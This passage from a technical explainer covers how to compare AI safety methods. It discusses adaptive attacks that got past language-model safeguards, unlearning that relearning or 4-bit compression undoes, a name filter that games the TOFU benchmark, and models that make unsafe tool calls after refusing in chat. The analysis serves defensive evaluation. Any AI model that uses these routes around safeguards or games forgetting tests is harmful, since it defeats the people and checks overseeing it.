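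If the new hospital treats mostly patients from such a group, the model with the best benchmark score could be one of the worst for its patients. The group's existence does not mean that any deployment will consist mainly of it. As in the invented example of methods A and B, the ranking would reverse because the mix of inputs changed, but here nobody had labelled the two kinds of input in advance.

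### When inputs depend on the defence

Nobody chose the X-rays at the new hospital to fool a particular model. An attacker makes exactly that kind of choice. An adaptive attacker chooses inputs after learning how the defence behaves, so in the causal diagram there is now an arrow from the method $M$ to the kind of input $Z$. The deployed failure rate becomes

$$P^*(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(m), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(m))$$

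As with the first replies in the refusal example, the weights now depend on the method, because they are the mix of requests that would arrive *if the developer deployed this method*.

A fixed attack set, meaning a list of attacks collected before the defence existed, cannot supply these weights. It contains the inputs that worked against older defences, in whatever proportions they were collected. Deployment logs cannot supply the weights either, because they record how attackers responded to the previous method. For a defence not yet deployed, the developer has to get people or software to attack it and see which attacks they choose.

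If all the attackers in the invented example switch to the kind of request each method handles worst, which for both is disguised requests, A fails on 30 percent of requests and B on 12 percent. On the original benchmark mix, A had the lower failure rate, at 3.9 percent against 6.6 percent for B.

Methods could also differ in which kind of input they handle worst. A third method might fail on 20 percent of plain requests and on no disguised ones. It would look perfect on a fixed set of only disguised requests, but adaptive attackers would switch to plain ones, and it would then do worse than B.

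A method that fails less often on every kind of request can still fail more often in practice if attackers adapt to it and not to its rival. Suppose method C fails on 2 percent of plain requests and 10 percent of disguised ones, while method B fails on 6 and 12 percent. C would fail 10 percent of the time in a popular product whose attackers have all learned to use disguises, while B would fail 6 percent of the time in an obscure product that receives only plain requests. Someone comparing the two products' logs would wrongly conclude that B is the better method.

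The formula also depends on overlap between the benchmark and the requests attackers make. Suppose the developer retrains A on the known disguises until it fails on only 3 percent of them, which lowers its failure rate on the old benchmark to 1.2 percent. Attackers may then find a kind of request that the benchmark never included, and the formula would have no failure rate to use for it.

### Attackers differ in skill

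Measuring how attackers respond is still not enough if they differ in unrecorded ways. Skilled attackers choose different inputs from unskilled ones, and may also be more likely to succeed with the same kind of input. In that case, skill influences both $Z$ and $Y$. The benchmark's failure rate for disguised requests is an average over the people who wrote them, so it will be wrong for a deployment where the attackers have a different mix of skill.

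In the invented example, suppose that skilled attackers wrote half of the benchmark's disguised requests.

| Failure rate on disguised requests | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| From skilled attackers | 58% | 12% |
| From unskilled attackers | 2% | 12% |
| Benchmark, half from skilled attackers | 30% | 12% |
| Deployment, a tenth from skilled attackers | 7.6% | 12% |

If ready-made disguises spread online and unskilled people use them, skilled attackers might send only a tenth of the disguised requests. A then fails on 7.6 percent of disguised requests and B on 12 percent, so their ranking reverses even though no request's label has changed. The two methods tie when skilled attackers send about 18 percent of disguised requests.

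With skill written as $u$, the correct formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_{z,u} P(y \mid do(m), z, u)\,P^*(z, u \mid do(m))$$

The attacker's experience, time and budget could serve as proxies for skill. The number of attempts should be included too, because Angell and colleagues found that changing it alone could reverse the ranking of two models. If none of these is recorded, the next best option is to hire testers at least as capable as the attackers the product will face, and to treat their results as a high estimate of what other attackers would achieve.

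### Re-testing defences for image classifiers

This problem first arose in research on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Researchers compare defences by robust accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. For years, researchers chose the attacks used to test their own defences, and many defences with impressive scores failed soon afterwards.

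In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They applied it to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack also changed the ranking of defences. On CIFAR-10, the reported robust accuracy was about 47 percent for one early adversarially trained model and about 61 percent for a later defence called feature scattering. Under AutoAttack, the older model scored 44 percent and feature scattering scored 37 percent. A developer who relied on the published figures would have replaced the stronger defence with the weaker one. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 71 percent to about 1 percent under AutoAttack.

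RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and other researchers set up soon afterwards, evaluates defences with AutoAttack by default, which makes the scores much easier to compare. AutoAttack follows the same procedure for every model, but it searches for inputs that defeat the particular model under test, so the inputs depend on the defence.

AutoAttack is still only one procedure, and researchers can design a defence that it handles badly, whether or not they mean to. The defence's score would then be too high. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks that outsiders design for a specific entry, and AutoAttack flags some cases where its own score may be too high. The scores also cover only the permitted kind of change to the image, so a model that resists tiny changes to every pixel may have no protection against a large change to a few pixels.

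### Comparing safeguards on language models

Published defences for language models had the same weakness. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although attacks on most of the twelve had success rates near zero in the originally reported tests.

In a fair adaptive comparison, attackers should spend the same effort on each defence rather than try the same prompts. Testers can then report how much a successful attack costs, without having to define a representative mix of inputs. In July 2026, testers tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. They broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

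This supports ranking the two stronger models above the two weaker ones at that level of effort. It does not rank the two that withstood the attacks, since one may take much more additional effort to break than the other. The companies' models also differ in their training and filters, and perhaps in how much they know about dangerous subjects, so the result cannot show which safety method made the difference. To learn that, someone would have to add or remove one safeguard on the same model and let the attackers adapt each time.

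A simpler test had already produced a partly similar ranking. In February 2026, testers asked recent models, without using any attack, to write persuasive material on topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complied with almost none of the most extreme requests, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. The two tests used different model versions and covered different kinds of harm, so their agreement only hints that simple tests can find the weakest safeguards. That would make sense, because attackers don't need adaptive methods when a model complies with direct requests.

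For the same reason, an old attack set can be enough to reject a defence but never to approve one. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in 2026, a publicly available attack on its predecessor worked on it without modification. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area that testers tried, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. At such high success rates, it hardly matters if the attackers' skill goes unrecorded, because more skilled attackers could not do much better. If the same attacks had all failed, the developer would have learned only that those attacks no longer worked.

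### Whether worst-case tests are too pessimistic

Many developers object that hardly any of their users are determined attackers. If a company chooses its safeguards by their worst-case performance, it may give up protection or usefulness in ordinary cases to stop something that rarely happens. The loss can be large. On Colored MNIST, IRM's resistance to a reversal of colours came with 16.6 points less accuracy in familiar conditions. When data changes naturally, nobody is looking for the model's weaknesses, so the worst imaginable dataset is a poor guide to the data the model will receive.

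The objection is sound when it concerns how much weight to give the worst case, which depends on who uses the system. Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests that come from adaptive attackers, and suppose the rest keep the benchmark mix. Then A fails on $3.9 + 26.1r$ percent of requests and B on $6.6 + 5.4r$ percent, so A is the better choice when $r$ is below about 0.13 and B is better above that. An internal tool for vetted employees may be well below that share, while a free public chatbot could easily be above it.

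Counting failures equally may still understate the harm adaptive attackers do, because people who work to get an answer are more likely to use it. If a success by an adaptive attacker does ten times as much harm as any other failure, B becomes the better choice once adaptive attackers send about 1.5 percent of harmful requests. A company that doesn't know whether the harm is equal or ten times as great therefore cannot choose between A and B when adaptive attackers send between 1.5 and 13 percent of harmful requests.

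The share can also change quickly. One skilled person may need weeks to find an attack, but once it is public, thousands of people can copy it without understanding the defence. A safeguard that was the right choice at launch may then stop being so within days, so a developer who relies on a low value of $r$ needs to monitor traffic and have a replacement ready.

Worst-case tests can also be too *optimistic*. The 30 and 12 percent in the example are the worst results among the kinds of request the testers thought of. A red team, a group hired to attack the system, finds only the weaknesses it has the time and skill to find, so its result is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. That limit may be closer to the true worst case for one method than for another. If the red team spent a month on A and an afternoon on B, B might lead only because the team searched it less thoroughly.

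## Unlearning methods when the measure or the deployment changes

Nobody can directly observe whether a model still has a piece of knowledge, whereas people who attack a robustness defence can see whether the attack worked. Testers of unlearning methods therefore measure something related, such as accuracy on an exam. The ranking of two methods can reverse because deployment changes the models, or because a second measure ranks the same two models differently.

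### Three ways to make a model forget

As a formula, the weighted sum that most unlearning methods minimise is

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the forget loss $\ell_f$ penalises remembering the forget set $D_f$, the retain loss $\ell_r$ penalises losing knowledge of the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the second penalty. Fan and colleagues compare twelve methods, which they group into three families by the kind of forget loss.

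Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. The simplest, gradient ascent, keeps increasing the model's error on the forget set and often ruins the model. NPO (negative preference optimization) adds a brake. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

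$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss pushes down the answer's log-probability with a force of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and weakens as $r$ shrinks. With $\beta = 0.1$, the force has fallen by a third once the answer is a thousand times less likely than before. Under gradient ascent, the force does not weaken. Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of the old answer.

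Representation misalignment methods scramble what happens inside the model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) takes the activations at a middle layer, $M_\theta(x)$, and trains them to match a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by a constant $c$, whenever the input $x$ comes from the forget set:

$$\ell_f = E_{x \in D_f}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

The layers after that point then have little to work with.

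Rejection methods train the model to answer forget-set questions with a refusal such as "I don't know". One uses DPO (direct preference optimization) to make the refusal more likely relative to the original answer. Another, IDK+AP, trains on the refusals directly and adds a loss term that preserves normal answers to other questions. Like refusal training, these methods may leave the knowledge in the model.

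### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brought the three most used unlearning benchmarks into one software framework. One of them, TOFU, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can also train a model that never saw the ones to be forgotten. TOFU's main forgetting score compares the unlearned model with that model.

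MUSE applies a similar procedure to news articles and books. It tests whether the model can answer questions about the text, whether it can continue a passage word for word, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. WMDP starts from an ordinary model and tests it with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which random guessing scores 25 percent. There is no copy of the model trained without the hazardous material to compare it with.

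All three scores are surrogate outcomes, quantities measured in place of the outcome that matters. That outcome is whether anyone can recover the person's data after a deletion request or, for biosecurity, whether anyone gets real help with a weapon. A model can score low because the knowledge is gone, because the knowledge remains but doesn't appear in its answers, or because the model can no longer write a usable answer to anything.

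A surrogate measure can still rank methods correctly if a low score means the same thing for each. That is doubtful here, because a low score could mean that a rejection method has made the model withhold answers, as intended, or that a divergence-driven method has gone too far and destroyed the model's ability to write.

### Multiple choice against free text

Fan and colleagues applied all twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with biosecurity texts as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then asked the WMDP questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They scored the open-ended answers by entailment, which is the share of answers that a second model classifies as implying the correct answer.

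On multiple-choice questions, NPO and RMU scored about the same, at 28 and 27 percent. On open questions, the original model scored 0.70, RMU 0.16 and NPO 0.02, and two other judge models gave nearly the same scores. A tester who added the open questions to break the tie would pick NPO.

The NPO model's answers suggest that it scored low on open questions because it has trouble writing, so the score is little evidence of what it knows about viruses. It answered one question about virus particles by repeating "@nate" over and over. RMU's answer to the same question was also meaningless, but it consisted of English words. Fan and colleagues then looked at the scores that each model gave internally to the options A, B, C and D. NPO had lowered all four together, while RMU had mostly changed their order.

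The same comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, shows how much damage a multiple-choice test can miss.

| Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WMDP, open questions (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| School maths problems, worked in free text (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.90 |
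| Following instructions (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The two methods differ by only 4 points on MMLU, the usual check for collateral damage, but the NPO model solved none of the maths problems. Testers who use multiple choice to measure both forgetting and retention will miss a loss of writing ability on both tests.

The order of the rejection methods also reverses when retention is counted. IDK+AP left less of the forgotten material in its open answers than DPO did (0.07 against 0.24), but it did more harm to the model's other abilities, and Fan and colleagues rank DPO higher overall. They rank RMU as the best compromise of the twelve methods, based on the average of its ranks for forgetting and retention in both formats. This average weights the four ranks equally, but a company that only needs a model to sort documents into categories could reasonably ignore the two for open answers.

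### Retraining by attackers and by customers

People who retrain a model may undo its unlearning, on purpose or by accident. Fan and colleagues tested both cases. To test relearning, which an attacker might attempt, they trained each unlearned model for 100 steps on the forget set. To test unrelated fine-tuning, which a customer might do, they trained each unlearned model for 250 steps on maths problems, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, or on classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

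| Score on the forgotten material, Qwen2.5-14B (lower is better) | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After relearning | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After fine-tuning on sentence inference | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After fine-tuning on sentiment | 0.53 | 0.36 |

NPO resists relearning attacks slightly better but holds up much worse when customers fine-tune the model for unrelated purposes. On Llama, too, divergence-driven methods generally resisted relearning better than the other families, but this order could reverse after unrelated fine-tuning. Methods that resisted relearning also tended to resist attacks through the prompt.

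A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, and screens that data for hazardous content, has reason to prefer RMU. A company that publishes its weights has little reason to choose NPO for its 10-point lead after relearning, because both methods had lost most of their effect by then. The relearning also took fewer training steps than the 125 used in the unlearning runs on Llama.

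Some unlearning methods include protection against retraining. One combines NPO with IRM, the invariance method that rarely beat ordinary training on image benchmarks. Adding IRM made the forgetting more durable under both kinds of retraining, as did most of the other protections. TAR, which builds on RMU, also resisted both kinds, but it left the model with markedly worse free-text abilities than plain RMU did.

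### Compression: forgetting or damage?

The reversal of NPO and RMU after 4-bit compression occurred in tests on the books in MUSE. The full results also cover 8-bit compression and the retain set. All scores measure how well the model answers questions about the text.

| MUSE Books | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, forget set (lower is better) | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| RMU, forget set (lower is better) | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
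| NPO, retain set (higher is better) | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| RMU, retain set (higher is better) | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |

Damage can't explain NPO's rise, because compression only rounds the weights and adds no information about the books. So the uncompressed model must still have contained much of their content when it scored 2.10. A plausible explanation is that rounding to 4 bits can erase the small adjustments that unlearning made, because 4-bit numbers allow only 16 values, compared with 256 for 8-bit numbers.

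General damage from compression accounts for about 85 percent of the fall in RMU's forget score, on the rough assumption that such damage lowers the forget and retain scores by the same proportion. The retain score dropped by 57 percent. The same percentage drop would have lowered the forget score to 10.6, and it actually fell to 8.16.

The reversal doesn't depend on the fall in RMU's score, however. If RMU had stayed at 24.44, it would still have beaten NPO's 30.30, by 6 points instead of 22. The compressed RMU model reveals less about the books, but RMU isn't necessarily the better unlearning method at 4 bits. The gap between a model's score on what it should retain and its score on what it should have forgotten is 18.5 points for NPO and 17.7 for RMU, down from 53.2 and 35.1 at full precision. Neither method remains selective enough to be of much use. The developer would do better to compress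 to 8 bits, where NPO keeps its large lead and both models keep most of their other knowledge.

WMDP showed no comparable change. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was 28 percent at every precision for NPO. For RMU it went from 27 to 26 percent, with a modest loss on MMLU (60 to 56 percent). The two benchmarks differ in subject, in how the model acquired the knowledge, and in answer format, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these caused the different results. A developer therefore cannot treat the stability on WMDP as evidence about a deletion request, or the reversal on MUSE as evidence about biosecurity.

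### Harmless changes to the questions

Small changes to the test can undermine a result even when the model is unchanged. An early critique, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024), ruled out adversarial prompts and made only changes that an ordinary user might make.

The first test joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten author's data gets the forgotten-author question wrong and the retained-author question right. A DPO-style model refused to answer either. ECO, a method that detects forget-set questions and corrupts them before the model processes them, corrupted either both questions or neither. Both methods did well when questions about retained authors were asked alone, but much worse when they were paired with questions about forgotten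 authors. Gradient ascent had scored lower on the questions asked alone, and its score hardly changed when they were paired.

Next they took ordinary exam questions from WMDP's retain set and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", leaving the right answer in place. The untreated model generally did slightly better than before, but the RMU-treated model's accuracy fell to near chance. RMU had taught the model to break down whenever a certain kind of word appeared. The original benchmark didn't reveal this because such words rarely appeared in questions the model was supposed to answer.

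They also showed how easy it is to score well on TOFU. A filter that searches for the forgotten authors' names and replaces the output with an apology when it finds one scored 99.7 percent or better on every version of the forget set, and 100 percent on the retain set. Such a filter may be a reasonable product feature, but it removes nothing from the model and misses anyone who is described but not named.

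The WMDP paper cautions that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues found several papers that nonetheless claimed success based on WMDP alone.

### Forgetting inside an agent

A product can usually store facts outside the model's weights as well as in them. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested forgetting in an agent that reasons in steps and calls tools. It used 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer. It put the details to be forgotten in one place at a time: the weights, the prompt, or a store of either text passages or database records that the agent searches.

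They then read six channels: the agent's reasoning, its tool call arguments, the tool calls with their results, the retrieved passages, the final answer, and a summary they requested afterwards. A question counted as a leak if the secret appeared in any channel.

In a test with no unlearning method in use, an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B had access to a secret that was not in its weights. It leaked the secret on 22 percent of questions when it was in the prompt, 60 percent when it was in text passages, and 86 percent when it was in the database. Probes in the style of TOFU and MUSE detected no leak because they test only the bare model, which had never contained the secret. A clean test of the weights therefore doesn't prove that a product can no longer leak a customer's record, since the record may still be in the database.

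How much the extra channels matter depends on where the secret is stored. With database records, the final answer alone revealed the secret on 83 percent of questions, so a tester who read only the answers would have caught nearly all the leaks. With text passages, reading every channel raised the detected leak rate from 20 to 60 percent. When the secret was in the weights, reading just the summary along with the answer raised it from 15 to 68 percent. Across all the scorable combinations of model, storage place and method, reading all six channels instead of the answer alone changed 14 of 57 verdicts on whether a method worked.

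One of those methods, StaR, filters what the agent writes. With database records, it cut leaks in the final answer from 83 to 46 percent. But the secret still appeared in the tool results, so the overall leak rate stayed at 86 percent. Whether StaR failed depends on who can read the tool results. If only the company's engineers can, the filter gives some protection against outside users, but it does not satisfy a request to delete the data.

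### The best method depends on the base model

Yu, Jiang and colleagues also ran twenty published methods on secrets stored in the weights, with three base models. They gave each combination a score between 0 and 1:

$$(1 - \text{leak rate}) \times (1 - \text{change on retained people}) \times (1 - \text{added agent failures})$$

The last two factors penalize a method that stops leaks by breaking the agent. The table shows the leading method on each base model and ELM, the only method that met the benchmark's minimum standard of usability on all three models. "Collapse" means that the agent completed fewer than half of its tasks on either forgotten or retained people.

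| Score (higher is better) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| FLAT | **0.763** | collapse | collapse |
| RMU | collapse | **0.726** | 0.530 |
| LoKU | collapse | collapse | **0.743** |
| ELM | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.708 |

Some of these wins are nearly ties. On Mistral, a method called WGA scored 0.722, and with 200 questions, a leak rate near 25 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points. But the collapses are much too large to be noise. A developer who chose FLAT for Mistral because it was best on Llama would get an agent that fails every task. ELM is the cautious choice for someone who doesn't know which base model the product will use, but on Mistral it did worse than no method.

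The full ranking of methods changed less between base models than the winner did. A smaller comparison ran six methods three times on each of three base models. The rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.77 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order, but each model had a different winner. With six methods, swapping only two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94, even if those two are first and second. That correlation can be enough for a researcher studying what kinds of method work, but a developer deploys only one method and needs to know whether the top two have swapped.

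None of the twenty methods was shown to remove the secret. They were all tested with the same training budget, and ten of the benchmark's methods differed in some way from their original releases, so some might do better with careful tuning.

ECO did better than all twenty on Mistral and Qwen, scoring 0.91 and 0.92. But Yu, Jiang and colleagues gave it the true list of people to forget in place of its own classifier, so its K-Bench scores show what it would achieve with a perfect classifier. Thaker and colleagues had found that the classifier was the weak part. On WMDP it had learned to recognise a phrase that the test software put before each question, and without that phrase it was right only 37 percent of the time. Even with a perfect classifier, the information to be forgotten stays in the model's weights.

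An agent's output can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. On Llama, training the model to say "I don't know" reduced the leak rate from 77 to 7 percent, but the agent failed 98 percent of its tasks. When asked directly, the same model chose the right detail from four options 95 percent of the time. Neither format is reliably stricter, because multiple choice revealed knowledge here that the agent test had missed, but concealed the damage in the comparison by Fan and colleagues.

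### A cheaper test that kept the order

Changing how researchers measure forgetting does not always change how unlearning methods rank. In 2023, 1,121 teams entered the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Each team had to take a model trained to guess age from photographs of faces and make it forget some of the people in its training data. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results.

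They defined success as making the unlearned model indistinguishable from one retrained without those people. Training is partly random, so they compared many models of each kind. For each forgotten photograph, an attacker looks at a model's confidence in the right answer and guesses which kind of model produced it. If FPR and FNR are the attacker's two error rates, the distance between the two kinds is about

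$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1 - \text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1 - \text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

leaving out a small correction term. An attacker who is wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction gives a distance of 2.2, and one who is wrong 40 percent of the time gives 0.4. The evaluation uses the strongest attacker it can find for each photograph.

The most rigorous version of this test repeats the whole procedure 20 times, each time with 1,024 freshly trained models of each kind, for a total of over 20,000 of each. A version that needs less compute trains 1,024 of each kind once and reuses them. The two versions gave similar scores, and the ranking of the methods was stable. Only the version that needs the least compute, which starts every unlearning run from the same trained model, gave one of the leading entries a score that was clearly too low. The competition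 had used that version for practical reasons.

The ranking probably held because the test that uses less compute measures the same thing on the same task with fewer independent samples, which adds noise but doesn't change what the score means. Triantafillou and colleagues also tried a measure with a different meaning, the popular "accuracy gap", which compares the average accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models on the forgotten photographs. Methods with similar gaps had very different scores on the main test.

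The results also depended on the task. On a set of handwritten characters, some of the leading entries still beat older methods with little or no retuning, but others did not. The competition is therefore good evidence for spending less on repetitions, but weak evidence for replacing one outcome measure with another. It also used an image classifier, which has a fixed set of answers and so cannot produce gibberish.

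### Testing the tests

When measures disagree, researchers can test them on models that they know have or lack the relevant knowledge. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small models on material that included a set of TOFU authors and 30 on similar material without them. A measure is faithful if it gives higher scores to the models that have the knowledge. ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, scored a model with the knowledge above one without it 79 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. It can give a high score to an answer that repeats most of the expected sentence and gets only the name wrong.

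They also require a measure to be robust. Compressing the model should not change a verdict of "forgotten", and an unlearned model should not relearn the material faster than a model that never knew it. Their formula for compression is $\min(m/m', 1)$, where $m$ and $m'$ are the scores before and after compression, and a higher score means more remaining knowledge. The formula penalises a measure only when the score rises after compression.

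Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, point out that this rewards a fall caused by damage. Their alternative penalises movement in either direction:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}$$

On MUSE Books, the first formula gives NPO's rise at 4 bits a score of 0.07 and RMU's fall a perfect 1. The second formula gives them 0.13 and 0.50. It flags both results for inspection, but it does not distinguish real forgetting from damage.

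Lee and colleagues also propose a measure based on a model's internal activations. It uses the original model, a model retrained without the forgotten material, and the unlearned model. The first step runs the original model on a sentence about a forgotten author, replaces its activations at one layer with those of the retrained model, and records how far the log-probability of the correct name falls. A large fall means this layer normally carries the knowledge. The second step repeats this with activations from the unlearned model. If the knowledge is gone, the fall should be just as large.

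Each layer's score is the fall caused by the unlearned model's activations divided by the fall caused by the retrained model's, limited to between 0 and 1. The scores are then averaged, with more weight on layers that carry more knowledge. Suppose the retrained model's activations cause falls of 2 and 1 at two layers, and the unlearned model's cause falls of 0.5 and 1. The layer scores are 0.25 and 1, and their weighted average is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1)/3 = 0.5, so the original model can still recover half of the knowledge.

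Lee and colleagues compared this measure with 19 others, using 150 unlearned models for the robustness tests. It had the best overall score, and in the faithfulness test it separated models with the knowledge from models without it 97 percent of the time. TOFU's truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to right and wrong answers, did so 95 percent of the time. But it scored only 0.23 out of 1 for stability under relearning, against 0.90 for the new measure. A tester who looked only at faithfulness could easily have chosen the truth ratio.

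These comparisons also have an external validity problem. Both used invented authors and a model with about a billion parameters, and the best measure needs a retrained model, which nobody has for WMDP. That measure may well be the best choice for requests to delete a small, known set of documents. For hazardous knowledge, testers still depend on measures validated on a different kind of forgetting.

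### What to run before trusting a forgetting score

A tester can start with the cheapest checks and stop as soon as a method fails one that matters for the product.

1. Read fifty of the model's free-text answers, half of them on retained subjects. If the retained half is gibberish or refusals, the forgetting score means nothing.
2. Give the untreated and unlearned models the same tasks in free text, such as maths problems and instructions, as well as an exam like MMLU.
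3. Ask about the forgotten material in both formats. If the model does badly in free text but picks the right options, assume that it still has the knowledge.
4. Mix forgotten and retained subjects in one prompt, and put forbidden terms into harmless questions.
5. Repeat all of this on the exact version that will ship, with its base model, compression and data stores, and search every channel that an outsider or an auditor could read.
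6. If customers can fine-tune the model, do so on a few ordinary tasks. If anyone can download the weights, also retrain it on the forgotten material, and compare how fast it learns with a model that never had the knowledge, where one exists.

When two methods swap order between these checks, averaging their ranks is a poor way to choose between them. The developer should give most weight to the check closest to how people will use the product, and should reject both methods if neither passes that check.

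## Refusal training when a chat model is given tools

Developers usually test refusal training in chat, where a model withholds dangerous knowledge by writing a refusal. A model that can look up records, move money or send messages can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, and it may act before it refuses in its final message.

### How developers train and score refusal

The simplest approach uses demonstrations. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, then trains the model to make those replies more likely. The ordinary requests are needed to keep the model from refusing harmless requests too. When *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone, three were refusing 80 percent of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. With helpful examples mixed in, the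 selected versions refused about 90 to 93 percent of harmful requests and 14 to 23 percent of harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a variant in which the developer starts the model's reply with a few words of agreement and trains it to refuse anyway, so that refusal doesn't depend on how the reply begins.

Preference learning shows the model two replies to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. This can improve one outcome while making another worse. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, adding the preference method DPO after training on demonstrations cut wrongful refusals to 11 percent, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt. But 94 to 95 percent of its refusals were now in poor Hausa, because DPO rewards the difference between two replies rather than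 the quality of either.

Developers can also train a model to reason over written rules before it decides, using examples that include the reasoning behind each decision. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared this approach with training on demonstrations and with a preference method, using three models. Training on reasoning consistently produced a distinct kind of internal computation. None of the methods made refusal both spread over many components and easy to correct with small edits while preserving general ability.

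Consistency training, the newest of these approaches, starts from a request the model already handles well. It trains the model to behave the same way when someone disguises the request or adds something to it.

A chat benchmark typically reports the attack success rate on harmful prompts and the refusal rate on harmless ones. Either a script checks each reply for refusal phrases or a second model judges it. Neither rate measures what the model does with a tool.

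### The same requests with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in chat carry over to tool calls. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: a plain chat request, an ordinary request to a model with tools, and a request with tools plus extra pressure to comply. Each domain had five tools, for tasks such as placing trades or retrieving patient records. Fixed rules marked a call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or lacked a required approval. The rules flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs with tools, so false alarms explain little of the result.

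The table gives the results for ordinary requests with tools. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
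| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |

The fourth column is the paper's main measure:

$$P(\text{unsafe call with tools} \mid \text{refused in chat})$$

Counting only the requests that a model refused in chat separates a failure to carry refusals over to tool use from a failure to refuse in the first place. A model that never refused in chat and always made unsafe calls would have an unsafe rate of 100 percent, but no refusals to carry over. Mistral refuses fewer than half of the requests in chat, so its overall unsafe rate of 35 percent mixes the two failures. Its 29 percent rate covers only the requests it refused in chat.

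This measure is less suitable for choosing between models, because each model is scored on a different set of requests, the ones it refused. The column for all requests is fairer for that. Scoring only refusals also doesn't correct for how often a model uses tools. Command R called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama, so its low unsafe rate partly reflects how much less it uses tools in general. If a model's answers vary from run to run, the tester should also repeat the chat version, since the model might answer some requests on a second try even without tools.

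Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusal in chat is a poor guide to safety with tools, and they are right when it comes to comparing models. Five of the ten pairs of models change order when ranked by overall unsafe-call rate instead of chat refusal rate. Qwen was nearly tied for first in chat but came last with tools, behind even Mistral. Within a single model, though, refusing a request in chat still somewhat predicts safer behavior on that request with tools. All five models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat. Llama did so about half as often, while for Qwen the difference was only 10 percentage points.

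Extra pressure made little difference except for Qwen, whose share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call rose from 52 to 66 percent. The developer's standing instructions often mattered more. Compared with neutral instructions, instructions that stressed safety lowered the share for every model, including from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen and from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised it for Mistral (25 to 49 percent) and Command R (8 to 18 percent) but not for the other three models, and Qwen's share fell to 58 percent.

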